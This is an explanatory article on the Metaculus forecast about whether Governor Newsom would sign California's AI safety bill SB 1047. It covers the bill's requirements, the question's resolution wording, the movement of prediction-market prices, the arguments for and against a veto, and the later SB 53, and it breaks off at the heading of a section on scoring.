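# The Metaculus forecast on whether Governor Newsom would sign California's SB 1047

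## The bill, the question and the rules for resolving it

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before Newsom decided, Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public, asked its users whether the bill would be enacted before 1 October 2024. The question resolved No, meaning the bill was not enacted by the deadline.

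The forecast takes some care to interpret, because SB 1047 could have become law in a way that would still have counted as No.

### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop AI systems, while most state AI laws deal with what the systems put out, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. Kohler drew this distinction in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment commentary written while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was "covered" if its training both used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) also came under the bill if that work used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10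 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computing thresholds, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

The duties all aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for dangerous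 capabilities and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

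The Attorney General could sue for damages or a court order. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also face a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model (up to $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold), rising to 30% for later violations. The legal standard was "reasonable care", which Kohler notes had replaced a stricter "reasonable assurance" in the original draft. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees, contractors or unpaid advisers who reported violations to the state. This protection covered warnings about an unreasonably dangerous model even if the developer had broken no law.

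### The governor's three options

The governor of California can sign a bill, veto it or do nothing. Article IV, section 10 of Justia's *California Constitution* gives him until 30 September to return a bill with his objections if the legislature passed it before 1 September of an even-numbered year and he still has it on or after that date. If he does not return it by then, it becomes a statute. SB 1047 passed its last vote on 29 August, so this deadline applied.

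A California bill therefore becomes law if the governor does nothing. California has no "pocket veto", according to the California Department of General Services' *Bills (AB/SB)*, a page of the state's administrative manual. At the federal level, a pocket veto lets a president kill some bills by leaving them unsigned after Congress adjourns. Newsom could stop SB 1047 only by vetoing it.

Governors rarely take the third option, letting a bill become law without their signature. Micheli (2023), in *Historical Look at Bills That Became Law Without the Governor's Signature*, listed 14 such bills since 1999, the latest from 2016. Several were minor measures on subjects like dance studio lessons and pawnbrokers. As of October 2023, Newsom had never used the option. This record gave forecasters good reason to assign it a low probability, but not to rule it out, because Newsom was under pressure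 from both sides on SB 1047.

A veto was close to final. The legislature can override one with a two-thirds vote of the members of each house, but it had not done so on a bill since 1979. Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, dates that override to July, on a bill about insurance sales by bank holding companies. An override of a single spending item followed in February 1980. Vetoes stood even though most vetoed bills had enough support to override them. CalMatters (2024) counted 189 bills that Newsom vetoed that year, about 90% of which had passed with more than two-thirds support. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly with the votes of fewer than two-thirds of its members. A forecaster in September 2024 could reasonably focus on the governor's decision and ignore the chance of an override.

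### How a Metaculus forecast differs from a market price

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Users of the site enter a probability for each question and can revise it until the question closes. Metaculus computes the community prediction from these entries as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In an example from the site's FAQ, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. A simple average would be about 53%, because the low forecast would pull it down.

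Metaculus orders users' latest forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth. This lets the community prediction respond to news even when many early forecasters never update their forecasts.

Metaculus users compete for places on leaderboards and for tournament prizes, and they don't buy or sell anything. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says the site "is not a prediction market." On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. On Polymarket, where traders use real money, a winning share pays $1, so a price of 23 cents for Yes implies a probability of roughly 23%. A trader who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Manifold works similarly with play money. In 2024 it added a sweepstakes version,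 in which traders used a second currency, Sweepcash, for the chance to win cash prizes.

On Metaculus, each person has one standing forecast, however sure they are. In a market, by contrast, people with more money or conviction can have more influence. On the sweepstakes version of the main Manifold market about SB 1047, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, one trader bought 45,192 Sweepcash of No in a single order. An order that large can make the price more accurate, if the trader knows something, or less accurate. Either way, a price on Manifold or Polymarket is not a substitute for the community prediction on Metaculus, even when the questions look identical.

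### What counted as Yes

The Metaculus question was titled "Will California Senate Bill 1047", followed by the bill's long name and "be enacted before October 1, 2024?" The archived copy of Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* has only this title and the outcome. The resolution criteria (the rules for deciding between Yes and No) survive on a mirror market. This is a Manifold market set up to resolve the same way as the Metaculus question, but with its own traders and price. According to *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047*, the question would resolve Yes if the legislature passed the bill and it was "signed by the Governor into law before October 1, 2024", and No otherwise. Neither page gives the question's opening date, number of forecasters or fine print.

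An enacted bill has usually been signed, but a bill can also become law if the governor does nothing. If Newsom had taken no action on SB 1047 through 30 September, it would have become law and most people would have called it enacted. The question's criteria still pointed to No in that case, because he would not have signed it.

An unsigned SB 1047 would probably also have become law too late to count. A bill becomes law without a signature only once the governor's time to act has run out. Public.Law's *Government Code section 9516* reproduces the official certificate for such a bill, which describes it as having remained with the governor "through September 30". The California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2016) shows that a 2016 bill on controlled substances reached the governor on 1 September and became law without his signature on 1 October. On that precedent, an unsigned SB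 1047 would have become law on 1 October, and the question covered only what happened before that date. So even a reader who went by the title alone should have expected the question to resolve No if the bill went unsigned.

Metaculus's general policy suggests it would have applied its rules that strictly. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows their written text whenever possible. But it can annul a question, which cancels the scoring, if careful forecasters could read the wording in different and equally reasonable ways. Resolving the question as No despite a legally binding AI safety law would have prompted complaints, and annulment was at least conceivable, though No was still more likely.

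Other platforms worded their questions differently:

- Polymarket traders bet on whether SB 1047 "becomes law by September 30, 2024, 11:59 PM PT", according to the rules on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data. This wording needed no signature. But if the state had dated an unsigned SB 1047 to 1 October, it would have missed this deadline too, by a minute.
- The main Manifold market was on whether the bill would become law "this session", again with no signature required. Its rules allowed for an extension if the session ran late, so inaction by Newsom would very likely have led to Yes.
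- A smaller Manifold market, *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law*, had "signed" in its title, but its text was about whether the bill would be "turned into law" before 1 October with its shutdown requirement intact. That is the same mismatch as in the Metaculus question, the other way round.

One Manifold market, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, treated inaction as a separate outcome. On 20 September 2024 its prices were 77% for a veto, 17% for a signature and 6% for the bill becoming law with neither. At those prices, a forecast that the bill would become law should have been about six points higher than a forecast that Newsom would sign it. Newsom had no history of leaving bills unsigned, so 6% looks high, and the gap is a rough upper limit on how much the wording mattered.

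The prices did not line up that neatly. On the same day, the mirror market stood at 23%, which matches the combined chance of a signature and inaction (17% plus 6%), although only a signature should have counted. The main Manifold market stood at 26%. The mirror market's traders may not have read the criteria closely, or too few people may have been trading to keep the prices consistent. Small gaps between these markets are therefore weak evidence of disagreement about what Newsom would do.

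Two other edge cases were unlikely to matter. Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) unless a question names another time zone, and 1 October UTC began at 5 p.m. on 30 September in California. A signature that evening would have met the state's deadline and Polymarket's, but could have come too late for Metaculus unless the fine print set a local time. A veto override would have made SB 1047 law over Newsom's objection and without his signature, so it would not have counted on Metaculus. Polymarket's rules allowed for an override by keeping the market open after a veto, until the end of 30 September.

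Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before the deadline, so none of these distinctions affected the result. The main Manifold market resolved No the same day. The last trades in No shares on Polymarket were at 99.8 and 99.9 cents, so traders saw almost no chance of an override. The veto was not overridden, and the Metaculus question resolved No, as did its mirror on Manifold on 1 October.

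## How the probability moved from passage to veto

After the legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, forecasters seem to have given it about an even chance of becoming law. By 20 September, nine days before the veto, traders on Manifold put the chance at roughly one in four. The archived Metaculus page shows no community prediction for any date, so it is unclear whether Metaculus users also lowered their estimates. All figures in the table below come from other sources.

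The earliest figure is from a LessWrong forum thread, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. The archived copy is undated, but the participants discuss how legislators voted on a bill that had reached Newsom, so they were writing after the final votes of 28 and 29 August. The 50% probably came from Manifold, since the person who started the thread tagged three people because they held the largest No positions, and the discussion cites a Manifold question as evidence that a veto was more likely than usual.

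| Date | Platform | Latest major event | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 29 August, probably before 17 September | LessWrong thread, apparently citing Manifold | The legislature passes the bill | About 50% for a veto |
| Same thread | Two participants' own estimates | The legislature passes the bill | 80% and about 60% for a veto |
| 20 September | Manifold, main market | Newsom's "chilling effect" remark | 26% to become law |
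| 20 September | Manifold, mirror of the Metaculus question | Newsom's "chilling effect" remark | 23% to be enacted |
| 20 September | Manifold, three-way market | Newsom's "chilling effect" remark | 77% veto, 17% signature, 6% law without signature |
| 20 September | Manifold, "Will Newsom veto SB 1047?" | Newsom's "chilling effect" remark | 75% for a veto |
| 29 or 30 September | Polymarket, last trades | Newsom vetoes the bill | 0.1% to 0.2% to become law |

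The rows are easier to compare when each is converted to the chance of the bill becoming law, with or without a signature. An override was so unlikely that this can be treated as 100% minus the chance of a veto. The thread's figure becomes about 50%, and the four Manifold markets of 20 September range from 23% to 26%.

All of these readings date from after the legislature's final votes. Polymarket traders were already betting before then, since the market's rules on Struct describe the bill as still under debate in the Assembly. In all, 519 traders bet about $554,000 on that market. But Struct lists only the most recent trades, all at prices close to certainty, so they don't show how traders reacted to events in August. It is also unclear when the Metaculus question opened, so some of the events below may have happened before anyone could forecast on it.

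### February to July: little opposition in the legislature

Before the final votes, anyone forecasting enactment had to estimate both the chance that the legislature would pass the bill and the chance that Newsom would then sign it. A forecaster who thought passage was 80% likely and a signature after passage 50% likely should have forecast 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Once the bill passed, that forecast should have risen to 50%, even without new information about Newsom. A rise around the end of August would therefore not have shown that forecasters thought Newsom had become more likely to sign.

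SB 1047 met little resistance for most of its time in the legislature. Wiener introduced it on 7 February. Three Senate committees then approved it with no votes against, according to the log of legislative actions in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved it 8–0 on 18 June and the judiciary committee 9–1 on 2 July. Fortune (2024) reported on 15 July that the bill had so far moved swiftly towards becoming law.

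The bill's large majorities were poor evidence that Newsom would sign it, since most of the bills he vetoed that year had also passed by large majorities. Legislators also amended the bill ten times between March and August, so people who took a position in the spring were reacting to a different version from the one Newsom received.

### August: the fight moves to the governor

On 7 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. Many bills on that list go no further. The committee released the bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, on condition of substantial amendments. These were added to the text on 19 August.

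Some of the changes responded to requests from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Anthropic had told the committee's chair that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill, lists several of the requests. Anthropic wanted no civil penalties unless a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed state body called the Frontier Model Division, references to criminal penalties and perjury, and a rule that cloud companies check the identity of customers buying large amounts of computing power.

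Around the same time, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represents San Francisco, also opposed it. Both the letter and Pelosi's statement drew on an op-ed by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. Li had argued that the bill's shutdown requirement would badly damage open-source AI. The account calls this false, and the final text limited the requirement to copies of a model the developer controlled.

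The members of Congress had no vote on SB 1047. Their letter mattered to the forecast mainly because they addressed it to Newsom, the only person who could stop the bill after it passed. A forecaster could have lowered the chance of a signature without changing the chance of passage.

OpenAI then declared its opposition in a four-page letter. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a roundup that a supporter of the bill published just before the final votes, found only one specific objection in it, that Congress rather than a state should regulate the most advanced models. OpenAI also raised the possibility of companies leaving California. On 20 September, traders on a related Manifold market gave only a 12% chance that, if the bill passed, at least two AI organizations would move significant operations out of the state, citing SB 1047. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

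Anthropic moved the other way. In the week after the committee vote, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this. Amodei described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The roundup's author thought this understated the changes, and counted three of Anthropic's major requests as fully met, two more as mostly met and one as refused, which was to remove the customer checks.

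The letter stopped short of endorsing the bill, but it made signing somewhat easier for Newsom to defend, because a leading AI company was telling him the bill was workable while its competitors predicted serious damage to the industry. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, added his support on 26 August, saying it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial board endorsed the bill, and *The Economist* opposed it.

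The effect of each of these events on forecasts is unknown, because the earliest reading comes after all of them. The legislature's votes give a rough idea of how much opposition had grown. On 28 August the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. The Senate approved the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9 the next day, whereas only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

Some accounts give different vote totals from the legislative log, which is the source for the figures here. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* gives 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who supported the bill, cites 32–1 for the Senate in *In Support of SB 1047*, a post he wrote while the bill was on Newsom's desk. That was the May vote on an earlier version of the bill.

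### September: from about 50% to about 25%

Once the bill had passed, the forecast depended almost entirely on Newsom. The following week, Andrews described the bill as potentially a watershed in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The legislature presented it to Newsom on 9 September, which left him three weeks to decide.

The LessWrong participants probably wrote their thread during this period. Their estimates were well above the 50% in its title. One participant, apparently the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, put the chance of a veto at around 80%. Another put it at about 60% and said his Manifold position was largely an emotional hedge, so that he would at least win something if the outcome he feared came about. Otherwise, he would have bet less, in the same direction. The market price therefore did not simply reflect what its biggest traders believed.

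On 17 September Newsom said publicly that he had not made up his mind about the bill, as *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024) reported the next day. He also warned that the bill could have a "chilling effect". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later recalled this as a worry about smaller developers, whom the bill's cost thresholds largely exempted.

Three days later, the bill's chance of becoming law was about 25% on the Manifold markets. If the thread dates from before the remark, the implied chance had halved in less than three weeks.

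The remark is the most likely explanation for the fall. The congressional letter, Pelosi's statement, OpenAI's opposition, and the support from Anthropic and Musk were all public when traders were still at about 50%, so the price should already have reflected them. Most of the public news after passage came from people asking Newsom to sign, which should have raised the price if it had any effect.

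Traders would have needed fairly strong evidence to lower the probability from 50% to 25%, which takes the odds of the bill becoming law from 1:1 to 1:3. A single piece of news justifies that change if it is about three times as likely when the governor is going to veto the bill as when he is going to let it become law. A public warning about the bill's effects might be that strong, since a governor preparing to sign would have little reason to give opponents something to quote. But Newsom said in the same appearance that he was undecided, and an undecided governor could have given the same warning.

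Other explanations do not involve the remark. People like Nanda, who thought a veto was much more likely than the market price implied, had a reason to keep buying No, and their trades could have lowered the price without any news. Newsom's silence in early September may have worried traders. The 50% may also have come from a different Manifold market than the 20 September readings, although the markets in those readings had similar prices by then. Prices from 16 to 18 September would do much to settle this. A sharp drop on the 17th would suggest that the remark moved the price, while a steady decline since the start of the month would count against that.

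### The last appeals and the veto

Both sides kept lobbying until the end. Supporters made more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Labor unions, the National Organization for Women and several AI start-ups backed the bill, as did more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. SAG-AFTRA, the film and television actors' union, wrote to Newsom in support, and some employees of AI companies also urged him to sign.

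Supporters could also point to polls. The Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill, reported that 82% of California voters supported its core provisions. Opponents had published a poll with wording slanted against the bill. In a later poll, worded jointly by people from both sides, Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%.

The lobbying against the bill was less visible by this stage. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says that the investor Ron Conway, a Newsom ally who had given $200,000 to the campaign against the governor's recall in 2021, apparently lobbied for a veto. Forecasters would have had trouble weighing such private pressure because, unlike with petition signatures and celebrity endorsements, they could not see who was influencing Newsom.

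There are no readings between 20 September and the day of the veto, so it is impossible to tell whether the appeals changed anyone's forecast, or whether prices rose on hopes of a signature or fell further. Many of the calls and endorsements may have come before the 20th, in which case traders had already taken them into account and still expected a veto.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. One trader on the main Manifold market, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, believed that the *Wall Street Journal* had broken the story and presumed that someone close to the governor had leaked it. If so, traders who saw the article could have bet on the veto before Newsom's office announced it.

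The purchase of 45,192 Sweepcash of No on that market appears among comments reacting to the veto, so the buyer was probably trading on the news rather than predicting it. The same is true of the last Polymarket trades, made when only an override could still have turned the bill into law.

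## Why some expected a signature and others a veto

Forecasters who leaned towards a signature could start from the fact that California governors rarely veto bills. Those who leaned towards a veto thought SB 1047 was too unusual for that record to help much, and considered what Newsom personally stood to gain or lose.

### The case for a signature

Newsom signs most of the bills he receives. *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (Micheli, 2024) counted 1,206 bills that reached him that year, of which he vetoed 189, or 15.7%. The average over the past decade was 15%. Forecasters in September did not yet have the 2024 count, but CalMatters put his veto rate at 15% in 2023 and under 8% in 2021. Based on these rates alone, a forecaster should have given a bill on his desk roughly an 85% chance of being signed.

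The facts forecasters had about SB 1047 seemed to favor a signature. Both houses had passed it by about three to one, and Wiener had spent months amending it to meet objections. He told KQED that he had met with some of the bill's most vocal opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Stanford professors. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, the AI critic Gary Marcus thought these changes had left the bill "watered down" and mainly symbolic. Such a bill might have appealed to a governor who wanted to look serious about AI without doing much harm to the industry.

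Polls also favored the bill, although the results depended heavily on who wrote the questions. A July poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants tighter oversight of AI, found 59% of California voters in favor and 20% against, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). An August poll by the bill's opponents found 28% in favor and 46% against. Its question, reproduced in *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024), followed a warning that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies and jobs out of California.

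AIPI worded the poll in which voters favored the bill by 62% to 25% jointly with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. The question described the bill's main requirements and gave each side's argument. Opponents feared that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, while supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the pollsters surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September, and even among Republicans, 53% supported the bill. This is the best of the polls because an opponent had agreed to the wording and the result was still close to that of AIPI's earlier poll.

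Support looked weaker later in the same poll. After reading a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, including Pelosi among the opponents, the split was 48% to 33%. These results suggest that many voters had no firm view, though they don't show people changing their minds, because the questions were different. A governor risks less by vetoing a popular bill if few people will remember it at the next election.

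### The case for a veto

The fullest argument for a veto is in the LessWrong thread, mainly from the participant at 80%, who was apparently Nanda. The participant at 60% was probably Ryan Greenblatt or Eric Neyman, the other two traders tagged in the opening post, and said he agreed with Nanda's reasoning.

Nanda argued that Newsom probably did not want to anger the big technology companies or Pelosi, and had no comparably strong reason to sign. Nanda also argued that most voters who favored the bill were not paying attention, while its opponents were, and that some of those opponents had money and influence Newsom could use later.

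Participants thought this applied to Newsom more than to legislators because he wanted to be president. A presidential candidate needs national donors and the support of party leaders, and technology investors had already funded the campaign against his recall in 2021. People would also blame Newsom if he signed SB 1047 and AI companies left the state, whereas a legislator who voted for it was one of dozens.

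Pelosi's opposition made the pressure on Newsom easier to see. One participant believed she had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat. If so, Newsom could tell that a senior figure in his party cared far more about this bill than about the hundreds of others on his desk.

Each of these points had a weakness. Newsom had not always sided with technology companies, and had once proposed a "data dividend". Pelosi would be 88 by the 2028 presidential election, so her support might help him less by then. KQED noted that his presidential ambitions were presumably on hold because Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee. Newsom also risked looking soft on the technology industry if he vetoed a bill that most voters supported.

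### Which bills to compare it with

To move from a 15% chance of a veto to Nanda's 80%, a forecaster needed evidence that was about 23 times as likely to appear if Newsom was going to veto the bill as if he was going to sign it. That evidence would shift the odds of a veto from 3:17 to 4:1. Reaching 60% required evidence about 8.5 times as likely, and reaching 50% required evidence about 5.7 times as likely.

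Pelosi's statement and Newsom's ambitions could hardly justify a factor of 23 by themselves. But Nanda argued that SB 1047 was so unusually controversial that the average bill's veto rate was not a useful starting point. If bills this contentious had a 40% chance of a veto, evidence six times as likely before a veto as before a signature would raise that to 80%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the base rate, and nobody in the thread had a figure for contentious bills. One participant said the only evidence he had seen for a higher rate was the Manifold question itself, which is circular if traders use that rate to decide the price.

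There were several other ways to choose the comparison:

- **Bills decided after the session.** CalMatters calculated that Newsom vetoed about 18% of the bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned on 31 August. SB 1047 was one of these, so 18% is a slightly better starting point than 15%.
- **Bills vetoed on policy grounds.** Newsom cited the budget in about 40% of his vetoes and problems with the policy in about 40%, with some overlap. For a bill that cost the state little, the right base rate could therefore have been well below 15%.
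- **Bills with weaker support.** About 10% of the bills Newsom vetoed, or roughly 19, had passed without two-thirds support, and SB 1047 fell short of two-thirds in the Assembly. The veto rate for such bills depends on how many there were. If 60 of them reached Newsom, he vetoed about a third, but if 120 did, the rate was the usual 16%.
- **AI bills.** Newsom signed 17 of these in 2024. He vetoed at least two, SB 1047 and a bill to stop public agencies from using AI to replace call-center workers. This comparison favored a signature, but most of the 17 were much narrower.
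- **Bills the technology industry fought.** This is probably the closest comparison, but CalMatters sorted the vetoes by Newsom's stated reason and not by who had lobbied against the bill, so its count gives no rate.

A reasonable forecaster could have started with a veto probability anywhere from about 15% to 40%. The veto does not show that 15% was wrong, because at that rate Newsom still vetoes well over a hundred bills a year. To test the choice of base rate, someone would have to check what happened to bills with similar opposition over several years.

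### What the votes and remarks revealed

The person who started the thread thought SB 1047 had not been very controversial among California politicians. Another participant disagreed. He counted seven Democratic votes against it and guessed that this was among the most for any bill that reached Newsom, though he had not checked. He also thought that not voting was usually a polite way to vote no. Counting all 15 Assembly members who did not vote as opponents would make the result 48–31 instead of 48–16.

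The vote was a poor guide to what Newsom would do, partly because legislators faced different pressures than he did. One participant suspected that Pelosi's involvement had annoyed legislators, and some could have voted for the bill expecting Newsom to veto it.

Newsom's silence over the summer was harder to interpret. In August, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #78* that the bill would probably never have reached Newsom's desk if he had made clear that he opposed it. That made its arrival there a mildly good sign. But Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature. If Newsom had hoped to sign such a major bill, he would have had good reason to ask for changes while they were still possible.

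His remarks of 17 September were more informative. Besides the "chilling effect", he said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). Each comment favored narrower bills over SB 1047.

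Polymarket's odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the day of the remarks, according to Mowshowitz. Because the drop was so sudden, the remarks explain September's fall in prices much better than steady selling by people who already expected a veto.

Ball went further, saying that after the remarks a veto was obvious to everyone paying attention. He blamed the markets' remaining doubt on poor judgment and possibly too little trading. But he said this after the veto, when it was easy to be sure. Mowshowitz asked why people who had found the result so obvious had not taken the free money by buying No shares, which still cost about 80 cents and would pay a dollar. Ball was right that the remarks pointed to a veto, but Newsom had also said he was undecided, so it was reasonable to leave a 20% chance that he would sign.

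### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that they applied strictly to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

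Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach to regulation might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems could do and that could keep up with the technology.

Some of this matched what he had said on 17 September. He again stressed California's lead in AI, praised bills that dealt with "specific, known risks" and wanted safeguards against demonstrable risks. His complaint that the bill left out smaller models was new, and people found it the hardest part to believe.

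### Whether Newsom meant it

Mowshowitz called that complaint a pretext. He thought Newsom would plainly not have been more likely to sign a bill that also covered smaller models. Opponents had warned for months that the bill would hurt start-ups and academics, and Newsom had worried about a chilling effect. A broader bill would have made those problems worse. Mowshowitz thought the real reason for the veto was concern for the industry, successful lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions or some mixture of these.

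Others who had supported the bill agreed. In *Sad times for AI safety*, Aaronson called the explanation disingenuous and said nobody on either side took it seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that anyone held the view Newsom had expressed. Even Pelosi seemed to have understood the veto differently, since she thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", who might have to comply if the state regulated smaller models.

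A more charitable reading is that Newsom wanted to regulate AI by how people use it, and mentioned small models only to show why size was a poor guide to risk. A commenter in *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, similarly argued that "it's too weak" was not the reason Newsom had given. Mowshowitz accepted that regulating uses was a coherent position, but thought it was wrong. A capable general-purpose model can be put to almost any use, and once a developer releases one for anyone to download, the state has little control over what people do with it.

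In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball (2024) believed Newsom's statement that he intended to regulate AI more in the future, and pointed to the AI bills Newsom had already signed. Ball thought the veto was wise because SB 1047 covered too much at once, and he suggested splitting it into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency rules. He did not claim, as some of his critics first thought, that Newsom would have signed a broader version of the bill.

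Whether Newsom really objected to singling out the largest models is a separate question from whether he really wanted to regulate AI, and his actions over the following year point to different answers.

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted outside experts to help the state develop safeguards for AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly against SB 1047, led the group. The group published its final report in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

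*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) partly supported Newsom's objection to size thresholds. It concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone, because compute is a poor guide to risk and does not reflect how people obtain and use a model. But it suggested that compute could work as an easy first filter for deciding which developers needed closer scrutiny, since developers can estimate it before training starts. SB 1047 had used compute in much this way, to decide which models developers had to assess.

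The group was closer to the bill's supporters on what evidence policymakers needed before acting. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers did not have to wait for harm, just as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. They also favored whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting, all of which SB 1047 had included in some form.

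Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, also written by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, companies must publish information about their safety practices, including how they test models for dangerous capabilities, and report severe incidents to the authorities. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties. Legislators had dropped a requirement for outside audits, which left a law with the transparency and whistleblower parts of SB 1047, close to what Ball had proposed.

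SB 53 is good evidence that Newsom meant what he said about regulating AI. It also addressed his complaint that SB 1047 could not keep pace with the technology. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) highlighted a provision that has a state agency recommend updates to the law every year.

But Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, which makes it hard to believe that leaving out smaller developers was a decisive objection to SB 1047. He had said that a law covering only the largest models could mislead the public. Yet amendments had limited SB 53 to the state's biggest technology companies, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted shortly before the legislature finished with the bill. Mowshowitz was probably right about that part of the veto message, and Ball was right about Newsom's wider intentions.

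Newsom's signing of SB 53 is also some evidence against the simplest version of the donor theory. By the time the bill reached him, Meta had launched one new political fund in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had backed another. Transformer described the funds' aim as discouraging AI regulation. However, SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, so signing it may not have upset donors much.

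### Why a correct forecast does not settle the motive

Forecasters could have correctly predicted the veto whether they attributed it to Newsom's donors or to sincere worry about the industry. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested a third explanation to KQED, which was that Newsom and his advisers may not have known what the bill would do and may have decided that a veto was safer when so many people in the industry were warning of harm.

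Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that Newsom will put donors and ambition first, a 30% chance that he is sincerely worried about the industry, and a 30% chance that neither applies. The forecaster puts the chance of a veto at 90% in either of the first two cases and 15% in the third, which makes it 67.5% overall. After the veto, the donor explanation rises from 40% to about 53%, and the sincere one from 30% to 40%. Both rise by the same proportion, so the first is still a third more likely than the second.

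To tell whether Newsom was sincerely concerned about the bill or thinking mainly of donors, the forecaster needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. A record of Newsom's staff asking Wiener for specific changes would have favored sincere concern, but Wiener said there were no such talks. Newsom's later decision to sign a narrower bill fits sincere concern somewhat better, though a governor thinking mainly of donors might also have signed it once the most expensive requirements were gone.

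## How accurate the forecasts were

SB 1047 did not become law, so forecasters who gave enactment a low probability scored better than those who gave it a high one. The difference in scores depends on the scoring rule and on how long each person held their forecast.

### Scoring a single forecast

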